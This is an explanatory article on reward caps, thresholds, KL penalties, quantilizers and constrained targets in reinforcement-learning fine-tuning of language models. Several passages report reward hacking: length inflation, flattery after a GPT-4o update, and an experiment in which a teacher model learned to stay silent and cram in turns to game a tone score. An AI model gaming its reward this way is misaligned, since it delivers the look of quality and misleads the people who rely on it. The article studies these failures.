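# Reward thresholds and caps in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

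## Why developers limit the reward a language model is trained on

Reward thresholds and caps are limits that developers set when they fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. Some limit the score the model can earn, and others limit how far training raises it. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the first and longest stage of training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers usually then train it to imitate worked examples of questions and answers. Reinforcement learning comes next. Developers have the model write, score the result, and adjust the model so that it writes more of what scored well. The score only approximates what people want, and training the model too far toward a higher score makes it worse.

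In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the modern version of the method to 2017 work in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. OpenAI published the standard recipe for language models with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

### The training loop

In each round of training, developers draw a batch of prompts, and the model samples one or more responses to each. A scorer gives each finished response a numerical score. An update algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. The next round starts from the changed model. Because the score is for the whole response, it doesn't show which sentence contributed to it.

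The policy is the model being trained, and the reference policy is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Two algorithms for updating the policy appear often in the literature. PPO (proximal policy optimization) compares a response's score with a prediction of the score the policy would normally get on that prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the others'.

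In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of responses in which a person or an AI marked the better one. The reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Because it learns only from comparisons, its scale has no natural zero. Adding five to every score would leave every comparison unchanged, so a score of 4 means little by itself, which makes a threshold hard to set.

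A rubric reward comes from a judge, usually another language model, that checks a response against a list of written criteria. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. Some of the ten criteria are hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, while others require judgement, such as engaging language. For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the final answer with a known one or run a set of tests. This gives a pass/fail reward, which is 1 if the checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Developers also combine several scores, called component rewards, for example for helpfulness, safety and length.

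### Proxy reward and true reward

These scores only approximate what developers want from a response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes r* for the true reward, which captures what developers want, and r̃ for the proxy reward, the score that training optimizes. The difference, r* − r̃, is the proxy gap, and every kind of scorer has one. A reward model reduces many people's varied judgements to a single number, and it learns to reward features that happened to go with approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. An AI judge has its own biases. A checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score of 1 to a sound derivation and a lucky guess. Nobody can measure r* directly, so experimenters use a trusted substitute, such as a larger "gold" reward model.

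Early in training, proxy reward and true reward tend to rise together. But reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of response that were rare in the scorer's training data. For those responses, the score depends increasingly on surface features, and the two rewards can diverge. Overoptimization is training past the point where further gains in proxy reward come with lower true reward. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and then does badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy reward even on prompts it wasn't trained on, because the flaw is in the proxy reward itself.

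Wordiness is the clearest example. Human judges tend to prefer longer answers, and the reward model learns this bias from their judgements. Training then makes long answers more likely, whether or not they say more. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports the effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Under standard GRPO, its average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to discourage padding, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This gain was at least comparable to that of the standard training, so the extra thousand tokens had added very little. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2024) in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF brings to chat models over imitation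 alone.

These results show a proxy rewarding something useless, but they do not show true reward falling. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers satisfied more of the criteria that reward including something, while criteria that reward leaving something out showed almost no relation to length. This evidence is correlational, from 500 prompts at eight points in training, so it does not establish that the rubric's design caused the growth. Longer answers could lower true reward because they contain more claims, and each added claim may be wrong. Flattery similarly arises from human judgements that give too much weight to sounding supportive. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model told a user who professed to be a god and a prophet that this was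 "incredibly powerful".

### KL divergence and the KL penalty

The commonest restraint leaves the score alone and acts on how far the policy has moved. KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. For a prompt x, with π(y | x) the probability that the trained policy gives response y and π_ref(y | x) the probability under the reference policy, it is

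KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y sampled from π, of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x).

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and large when the trained policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write. Suppose the reference policy answers a question briefly half the time and at length the other half. A trained policy that answers at length nine times in ten has a divergence of 0.37 nats from the reference policy, and one that always answers at length has a divergence of 0.69 nats.

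A KL penalty subtracts a charge for this movement from the reward, so that training maximizes

average of r̃(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the developer chooses β, the price per nat. Suppose in the same example that a long answer earns 1 and a short one 0, and set β at 0.5. The policy that writes long answers nine times in ten earns 0.90 and pays 0.18, which leaves 0.72. The policy that always writes them earns 1 and pays 0.35, which leaves 0.65. The last step towards uniform length costs more than it brings in.

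Developers use the penalty because a scorer is most reliable on text like the text it learned from, and the reference policy writes roughly that sort of text. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it penalizes a real improvement as much as a bad habit that is equally far from the reference policy.

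### Where a limit can go

A developer who distrusts a score can limit the policy's divergence, the score of a single response, the average of a component reward, or the length of training.

A limit on single responses changes each response's reward before the update algorithm uses it. Under a reward cap of 5, responses that the reward model scores at 6 and 9 both receive a reward of 5, so the reward doesn't favour the higher-scoring one. A saturating reward keeps rising towards a ceiling, but each further point from the reward model adds less than the one before.

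A target level applies to the average of a component reward across many responses. For example, the developer might require average helpfulness to reach 5, or average length to stay under 300 words. A target restricts individual responses much less than a cap does, since a policy can average 5 by scoring 0 on half its responses and 10 on the other half.

Limits on divergence include the KL penalty and fixed budgets, which set a maximum divergence in nats. A stopping rule ends training, or selects an earlier saved copy of the model, when some criterion is met. It doesn't change the reward, but it gives the policy less time to exploit it. It is hard to know when to stop because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after the true reward has peaked.

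Pass/fail rewards need no added cap because they already have a maximum. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, so it earns no more at exactly 70 than at 71. Similarly, a model that solves a mathematics problem earns nothing extra for a more elegant solution. The maximum applies to each response, however, and the average reward can keep rising until every response passes. GRPO relies on differences in reward between responses to the same problem, so at that point the model learns nothing more from the problem. Before training, many developers therefore select problems that the model solves about 20 to 80 percent of the time, and some save harder ones for later in the run.

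### Satisficing

A reward that treats every response above some threshold as equally good resembles an idea from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon asked how people choose when they cannot list every option or work out what each would bring. One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An offer that reaches this price has a pay-off of 1, a lower offer has a pay-off of 0, and the seller takes the first satisfactory offer. Simon called the boundary the aspiration level, a term he borrowed from psychology. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, but one of Simon's reasons for giving both the same pay-off was that offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

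This way of choosing is called satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) defined it as forming an aspiration for how good an option should be, then ending the search once an option meets it.

Simon's two-valued pay-off has the same form as a pass/fail reward. His paper also covers choices with several components, such as a person comparing jobs who sets minimums for salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, and accepts a job that meets them all. Target levels for component rewards have much the same form. Simon also expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce, which resembles saving harder problems for later in training.

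Using a threshold is only weak evidence of satisficing, because a maximizer can use one too. In an appendix, Simon shows that a seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the acceptance price that maximizes expected proceeds, then reject every offer below it. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) give a second case in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*. If the aspiration level lies midway between the average rewards of the best and second-best options, only the best option meets it, so satisficing and optimizing lead to the same choice. On their account, reaching the aspiration level changes a satisficer's behaviour but doesn't affect a maximizer's choice.

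Here, "satisfice" means accepting any option that meets the aspiration level instead of seeking the best. Simon also used the word more broadly. In his Nobel lecture, he described finding the optimum of a simplified world as one way to satisfice. By that definition, any model that maximizes a proxy reward already satisfices, so asking whether it does would be trivial.

A developer who ends a run because the model is good enough has satisficed, but the resulting model may still push every task as far as it can. Caps, targets, penalties and stopping rules might produce a model that settles for a good enough result, or they might only make the training of a maximizer better behaved. Evidence for the first would have to come from how trained models act once they have reached a given level. One practice among developers offers some support for the second. Lambert records that many teams training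 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, removed the KL penalty as their runs grew longer and their rewards less prone to overoptimization, and that this left the models freer to explore.

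## What each kind of limit does to the best policy

Adding a limit to the training objective changes which policy scores highest. For KL penalties, target levels and reward caps, a few lines of algebra give that best policy exactly. Real training only approaches it, but the algebra shows where each limit pushes the model.

A small invented example helps. Suppose that for some prompt the model can give only four responses.

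| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 6 | −3 |

The proxy reward is accurate for A, B and C but badly wrong for D, a rare response that the reward model scores very highly. The reference policy's average true reward is 0.65.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write r(y) for the reward of response y. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another can't raise the average reward minus the KL penalty, so the last sliver must be worth the same on every response. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Differentiating the objective, subject to the probabilities summing to one, yields

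r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = the same constant for every response y.

Solving for π(y) gives the best policy, π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that no other policy does as well. The objective for any policy π equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), so every other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*.

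Under the formula, the odds of one response against another are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(difference in reward / β). With β at 1, each extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. D scores four points more than C, so its odds against C rise 55-fold, from 1:19 to almost 3:1. D ends up with 60% of the probability. Average proxy reward rises from 0.74 to 4.12, while average true reward falls to −1.26.

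Reweighting a distribution this way is called exponential tilting. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as exponential tilting and argues that the tilt can amplify errors in the learned reward. In the example, the response with the highest score also has the largest error, and the tilt increases its probability by the largest factor.

### A target for the average selects only the strength

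Now suppose the developer drops the penalty and instead requires the average proxy reward to reach a target t, choosing the policy that meets it with the least KL divergence. To solve this, give the requirement a weight λ and minimize

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ × (average of r(y) − t).

The target t is a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best for a given λ. Reversing the sign and dividing by λ leaves the average of r(y) minus (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π_ref). This is the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/λ, so the solution is the same tilted reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, obtain the same tilt when they minimize the divergence at a given average reward. Average reward rises steadily as β falls, so each target above the reference policy's average corresponds to one value of β. A fixed budget of KL divergence likewise selects one of these tilted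 policies. Developers who train towards a target with a Lagrange multiplier are searching for the corresponding β.

A target can still be more convenient to set, because β is hard to interpret. Dymetman gives the conversion for pass/fail rewards, so a developer can choose a pass rate and calculate β from it. Under the penalty, the best policy's odds of passing are exp(1/β) times the original model's. Raising the pass rate from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds by 36, which requires a β of about 0.28.

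But a target, like a penalty, can't limit D's probability without also limiting C's. In the example, a target of 2 gives D 19% of the probability and lowers true reward to 0.32. For this reason, even the most useful target, about 1.0 (equivalent to a β of about 4.3), yields a true reward of 0.71, barely above the reference policy's 0.65.

The small gain is expected because proxy and true reward are positively correlated under the reference policy, and whenever that holds, a very weak tilt raises true reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study proxies that carry little information about what the designer wants, under conditions where a sufficiently capable maximizer of such a proxy causes a catastrophe. Even then, some proxy combined with the right strength of KL penalty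 does better than the uninformed starting policy. The theorem shows that a good strength exists but provides no way to find it, and the paper adds that constraining a system in this way limits the value it can produce.

Without the requirement to stay close to the reference policy, a policy that always gives C and one that gives A two-thirds of the time and D one-third would meet a target of 2 equally well. The second policy has a true reward of −1.

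### A cap on each response changes the policy's shape

With the proxy reward of each response capped at 2 and the penalty restored with β at 1, C and D both earn 2. The formula therefore multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor, so C is still 19 times as likely as D after training. C's probability rises to 50%, D's rises only to 2.6%, and true reward reaches 1.22.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL (nats) | True reward |
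|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 0 | 0.65 |
| No cap, β = 1 | 7% | 12% | 21% | 60% | 2.21 | −1.26 |
| Average target of 1.0 | 41% | 31% | 25% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Cap at 2, β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 50% | 3% | 0.32 | 1.22 |
| Cap at 2, β near 0 | 0% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 1.61 | 1.75 |

The cap improves the true reward by changing where the policy moves, not by making it move less. An uncapped policy that moves the same 0.32 nats earns a true reward of only 0.48, because much of its movement is toward D.

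A cap also reverses the effect of weakening the penalty. Without a cap, lowering β towards zero moves all the probability to D, for a true reward of −3. With the cap, lowering β removes A and B and leaves C and D at 95% and 5%, for a true reward of 1.75. In general, optimizing a capped reward with a very weak penalty is safe when the responses at or above the cap have a higher average true reward, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, than those below it.

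This condition depends on where the cap sits. With a cap of 4, only D can reach the ceiling. True reward is then 0.61 at a β of 1, slightly worse than with no training, and goes to −3 as β approaches zero. A cap of 1 is too low, but it only reduces the gain, and true reward still approaches 1.30. The developer therefore needs some idea of where the proxy stops being reliable, and guessing too high does more harm than guessing too low.

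A cap also limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, 2026) prove that if every reward lies between 0 and B, the best policy's KL divergence is at most of the order of B/β. They warn that a bound isn't enough, because the best policy also inherits the reference policy's biases. In their example, a model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these at 1 and 2. Training on those values with β at 1 raises the neutral answer's share only to 23%, while exaggerating the rewards to 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. They also prove that, within fixed bounds, the best reward to train on has just two levels.

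Keeping the reference proportions also requires a KL term. If β is zero, always giving C and always giving D both earn the maximum capped reward of 2, although C's true reward is 2 and D's is −3. Dymetman makes the same point about pass/fail rewards, where infinitely many policies pass every time and so earn the same average reward. Training begins at the reference policy, where C is far more common, but nothing in the objective keeps it that way. Developers who cap a reward and remove the KL penalty, as many teams training reasoning models have done, can't count on the proportions in the last row of the table.

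Even with a small penalty, a real network may not reach those proportions, because it can represent only some policies and training selects the best of these. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in a toy problem with three passing responses and two failing ones. One passes 93% of the time and stays close to the reference proportions. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. When β is below about 0.06, the narrower policy scores higher on the objective because its five extra points of pass rate outweigh its extra divergence. Dymetman uses this to explain why models trained on pass/fail rewards often lose variety in their answers.

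### Quantilizers and the bound on harm

The policy in the last row of the table amounts to sampling from the reference policy and keeping only responses that reach the cap. In work published in 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a closely related agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their reference probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches 0, it chooses the best action in that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing.

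In the example, q is 0.20, the combined reference probability of C and D. Every response that passes becomes 1/q = 5 times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, which is log(1/q), or log 5 = 1.61 nats here. Dymetman proves that no other policy that always passes is closer to the reference policy.

The bound on harm follows from the same ratio. Let c(y) be the harm that response y does, a number that is never negative. Since no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

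expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the reference policy.

Taylor's result thus limits the expected harm from choosing among the top 10% of actions to ten times that of the reference distribution, and among the top 1% to a hundred times. The bound holds even if nobody knows which responses are harmful. If D does 3 units of harm and the others none, expected harm in the example rises from 0.03 to 0.15, the full factor of five that the bound allows. The bound also holds under a cap for any larger β, because the probability of each response at the cap then rises by a factor of less than 1/q.

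A limit on KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee about rare harms than a quantilizer does, because KL divergence is an average over responses, while a quantilizer limits the increase in each response's probability. With the same 1.61 nats, a policy could raise D from 1% to about 50%, while the quantilizer could raise it only to 5%.

Taylor's quantilizer fixes the fraction q, but a reward cap fixes the score, so q depends on how often the reference policy reaches that score. On an easy prompt, half the responses might pass, and the factor 1/q in the bound is 2. On a hard prompt where one response in 10,000 passes, the factor is 10,000 and the bound guarantees little. Using the same cap for all prompts therefore gives the weakest protection on the hardest ones.

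Repetition also weakens the guarantee. An agent that chooses separately from the top 10% at each of ten steps could make some sequences of actions ten billion times as likely as under the reference distribution. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. But quantilizing offers an answer to a familiar objection to satisficing, that an agent could reach a good enough result by building a maximizer. If the reference distribution makes such delegation very rare, a quantilizer will seldom choose it.

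Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. For example, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although it was meant to travel and stay upright. In all three tasks, standard reinforcement learning earned a high proxy reward but a low true one, and quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better. Compared with simply imitating all the demonstrations, choosing from the top 1% did clearly better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Most of the protection seems to have come from staying close to human behaviour, and selection added to it only sometimes.

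### What a cap costs when the high score is right

Suppose now that D has a true reward of 6. The proxy then matches the true reward for every response, and the uncapped policy at a β of 1 earns a true reward of 4.12. The cap at 2 cuts this to 1.46. Weakening the penalty raises it only to 2.20, because the capped reward is still no higher for D than for C. The cap raised the true reward by about 2.5 points when D was bad and lowers it by about 2.7 when D is good, although the proxy scores are identical in the two cases.

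Carey's theorems generalize this trade-off. They treat true reward as the sum of the proxy and a hidden remainder. The developer knows only that the remainder isn't too low on average in the demonstrations. If the remainder has an upper limit, so that the proxy can't underestimate true reward by much, some quantilizer offers the best worst-case guarantee. If the remainder has a lower limit but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or copying the demonstrations, never from a quantilizer in between. A capped reward can greatly underestimate true reward because it ignores quality above the cap.

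Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped. The agent has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses, although these may decide whether its strategy makes money. When most of a task's value comes from rare, exceptional results, capping the reward is a serious error in specifying it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty depends only on changes in probability, so doubling D's probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.004 nats to the KL divergence whether D scores 6 or 600. If D scores 600, the same change adds about six points to average proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* develops this observation into a theorem about heavy-tailed errors. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

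A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the reference policy produces responses that the proxy overrates by more than t points with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise this probability to 10/t, which increases average proxy reward by about 10 points or more. For t = 1,000, the policy gives such a response 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. As t increases further, the divergence approaches zero, but the policy still gains about 10 points or more.

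This isn't possible when the error has a light tail. If the probability of exceeding t is exp(−t), the same ten-point gain requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, however extreme the errors are.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence, but their true reward is no better than the reference policy's. The formula for the best policy also fails in this case, because Z is infinite for every β. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true reward grow without bound.

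A cap limits how much a policy can raise its average reward by occasionally giving extreme responses. With a ceiling of 10 points per response, giving an extreme response 1% of the time adds at most 0.1 to the average, and giving one every 100,000 responses adds at most 0.0001. The ceiling has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues consider applying a bounded function to the average reward instead, and find that nearly optimal policies then earn almost no more true reward than the reference policy. A few enormous scores can bring the bounded average close to its limit, after which the policy does best under the objective by returning to the reference policy everywhere else. The ceiling must also be moderate. If the developer conditions on a very high proxy reward and the error has a much heavier tail than true reward, most responses qualify because of error, and average true reward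 falls back towards the reference policy's.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They scored random text with two open reward models, one small and one with seven billion parameters, and scored ordinary model-written text with the larger one. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for unnatural text with very high scores. The best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02. Two models are a small sample, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error without proving it. More importantly, overoptimization happens despite the apparently light tails. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on true reward, as in the four-response example, where D scores high but has low quality. A KL penalty can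 fail in such cases even without heavy tails.

### When the reference policy is itself a learned imitation

All these guarantees are relative to the reference policy. A developer who relies on them assumes that the reference policy rarely does anything terrible, and that the trained policy diverges little from it in the situations that matter.

The second assumption can fail without the developer noticing. If the KL divergence on some set of prompts averages at most κ, the share of responses with any given property can change by at most the square root of κ/2. A κ of 0.02 nats allows a change of up to ten percentage points. But *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that this bound applies only to the kind of prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. A small KL divergence during reasoning training therefore does not limit how much less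 safe the model becomes in plain chat.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) challenge the first assumption in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Training the reference policy to imitate human text makes it assign reasonable probability to what people do, but does not ensure that it rules out what people would never do. If people never take some action and the reference policy gives it a small probability, a new policy can match the reference policy exactly and still have infinite KL divergence from human behavior.

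Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how its demonstrators behave, giving simpler hypotheses more weight. For each hypothesis, another makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts a switch to maximizing reward. Since the event has never happened, both fit the data equally well, and the second is less probable only because it takes a slightly longer program to describe. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to the switch, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning can make it with a single modest increase in KL divergence from the imitator. The size of that increase doesn't depend on how trustworthy the demonstrators were. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

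Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning to play a teacher, while another copy played a student. The teacher earned reward when software judged the student's replies to be positive in tone, and its total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also replied with silence, which scored a neutral 0.5, and the teacher shortened the spacing between turns to fit in more replies. The teacher used much of its divergence budget in the first few turns, after which continuing the pattern added little divergence. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat version's in 89% of comparisons and better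 than the 10-nat version's in 85%.

The experiment supports part of the argument by showing that, with a modest budget, a policy can switch permanently to a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever display. The behaviour was bad but fell short of the predicted failure, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current models were too weak to show that failure exactly. The theorem also assumes an idealized imitator that is very different from any real network.

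A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem than a KL budget is. If the imitator gives a dangerous plan a probability of one in a million, choosing from the imitator's top 10% raises that to at most one in 100,000, while a KL budget of 14 nats is enough to make the plan certain. But the quantilizer's limit still depends on the probability the imitator gives the plan, not the probability that the people it imitates would choose it. A cap must also apply to the right quantity. Capping each student reply at 0.5 would not have stopped the silent teacher, which could still raise its total by fitting in more replies.

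Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure of the difference between two policies, would be worse than using a KL penalty, since the only actions it makes more likely are reward-maximizing ones. Imitation itself is not the main worry. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, argues that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy rather than abandoning KL penalties. This policy would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrators assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the system would ask a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the demonstrators is among the hypotheses, staying close to this policy guarantees staying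 at least as close to the demonstrators. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute such a policy for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it would sometimes have to stop for help and might limit superhuman performance.

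## Target levels for component rewards

With a single reward, a target for its average only sets the strength of a KL penalty. Targets also determine how much each score counts when the training reward combines several scores. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced targets for this purpose in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They estimated each component reward's proxy point, the value beyond which true reward starts to fall. They then trained a small language model to bring each component to that point and keep it there.

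### Why fixed weights fail

Developers usually train a model to maximize a weighted sum of component rewards, with fixed weights. This sum can keep rising after one component has stopped tracking true reward. Components also rise at different speeds. Suppose helpfulness reaches its proxy point after 50,000 training steps and detail after 100,000. Stopping at 50,000 steps leaves detail too low, and stopping at 100,000 leaves helpfulness overoptimized. A developer could search for weights that bring both scores to their proxy points at the same step, but those weights would suit only that length of training.

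Correlation between components makes the proxy points themselves hard to find. Suppose true reward depends on average helpfulness h and average detail d as

8h − h² + 4d − d².

True reward reaches its maximum of 20 when helpfulness (h) is 4 and detail (d) is 2. A developer who doesn't know the formula might train on one score at a time and note the score at which true reward starts to fall. But helpful answers tend to be detailed, so suppose that training on either score raises both equally from zero. In both runs, true reward is then 12h − 2h², which peaks at 18 when both scores are 3. The developer would conclude that both proxy points are 3, which is too low for helpfulness and too high for detail. Choosing positive weights for the two scores also isn't enough to reach the best pair, because training has to raise helpfulness while holding detail down.

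### Estimating the proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on DailyDialog, a dataset of human conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next utterance. Two component rewards compared its utterance with the one in the dataset. The first, METEOR, is a machine-translation metric that measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second, the intent score, is 1 if a classifier assigns the two utterances the same purpose, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

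Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of six other text metrics as a stand-in for true reward. Three measure overlap with the wording in the transcript, and the other three measure the variety and length of the model's output. The researchers wanted an evaluation score that would rise and then fall as each component increased, so they could study overoptimization. They did not intend it to represent human preferences.

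To find the proxy points, they ran PPO ten times without a KL penalty, five times on METEOR alone and five on intent alone, with a different random seed each time. The evaluation score rose and then fell in both sets of runs. They recorded both component scores and the evaluation score at 20 points in each run. They then fitted a smooth surface that predicts the evaluation score from the two component scores, ignoring regions with few measurements. The surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which became the targets. These values differed from the peaks that the single-reward runs had suggested.

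No run had reached this highest point, so the targets are predictions. They don't seem to depend on very frequent measurement. The surface kept the same basic shape with only five measurements per run, for a total of 50 instead of 200.

### The training loop

Write v_i for the policy's average on component i, θ_i for its target, and v_0 for the average of whatever reward training still maximizes. In its basic form, the constrained problem is to

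maximize v_0, subject to v_i ≥ θ_i for every component i.

Moskovitz and colleagues prefer to use the negative of the KL divergence from the reference policy as the objective v_0. The goal of training is then to find the policy closest to the reference policy among those that meet the targets. Without the targets, the best policy would be the reference policy.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each condition a Lagrange multiplier μ_i and form

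L = v_0 + the sum over components of μ_i × (v_i − θ_i).

Updates to the policy raise L, while updates to the multipliers lower it. Lowering L means increasing μ_i when component i is below its target and decreasing μ_i when it is above. A component that falls short therefore counts for more in the next policy update. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, and the scorers compute every component reward and the KL divergence.
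2. For each of these quantities, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better a choice of token turned out than the policy's usual result from that point in the text.
3. The algorithm adds up the advantages, weighted according to the current multipliers, and makes an ordinary PPO update with the total.
4. Each multiplier changes in proportion to its component's shortfall, θ_i − v_i.

Noise in these estimates can make the multipliers unstable, so Moskovitz and colleagues convert each one into a bounded weight. For minimum targets they use the sigmoid function, which gives a weight between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0 becomes a weight of 0.50, a multiplier of 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. The weight on the KL term is the number of components minus the sum of their weights. If both components are far below their targets, their weights approach 1 and the KL weight approaches 0. Training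 then optimizes the component rewards almost alone until they get close to their targets.

For exact targets they use the tanh function, which ranges from −1 to 1 and so allows negative weights. A negative weight makes training lower a component that has exceeded its target. It can also hold down a component that rises only because it correlates with another, like detail in the earlier example.

Using low momentum in the multiplier updates kept a component's weight from staying high after the component had reached its target. Measuring the shortfall from the rewards that responses earned, instead of from PPO's predictions, avoided early errors in judging whether the policy was meeting its targets.

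As with a single reward, targets make it easier to find weights that a developer could in principle have set by hand. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which applies the loop to models that write database queries, points out that each target corresponds to a particular best multiplier.

### Four ways to use a target

Targets can enter the objective in several ways, and Moskovitz and colleagues compared four of them with ordinary PPO.

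| Method | What training maximizes | Limits | What happens when a component passes its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of components | KL divergence under a limit | No target, so training keeps raising it |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of component scores to their targets | None | The penalty grows with the square of the excess |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Each component at least at its target | Its weight falls towards zero |
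| All-PPO | Weighted sum of components | Each component at most at its target, KL divergence under a limit | The multiplier counteracts further increases |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the reference policy | Each component exactly at its target | Its weight can turn negative |

PPO-SAT comes closest to satisficing in form, since any policy that hits the targets is acceptable. It subtracts the squared distance between each score and its target, multiplied by a fixed weight, so the weights must again be chosen. Penalising each response's squared distance also differs from setting a target for the average. The target for intent is a match 48% of the time. If the penalty applies once to each response, an utterance with the right intent scores 1 and its squared distance from the target is 0.52² = 0.27, while one with the wrong intent scores 0 and its squared distance is 0.48² = 0.23. The penalty therefore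 slightly favours the wrong intent.

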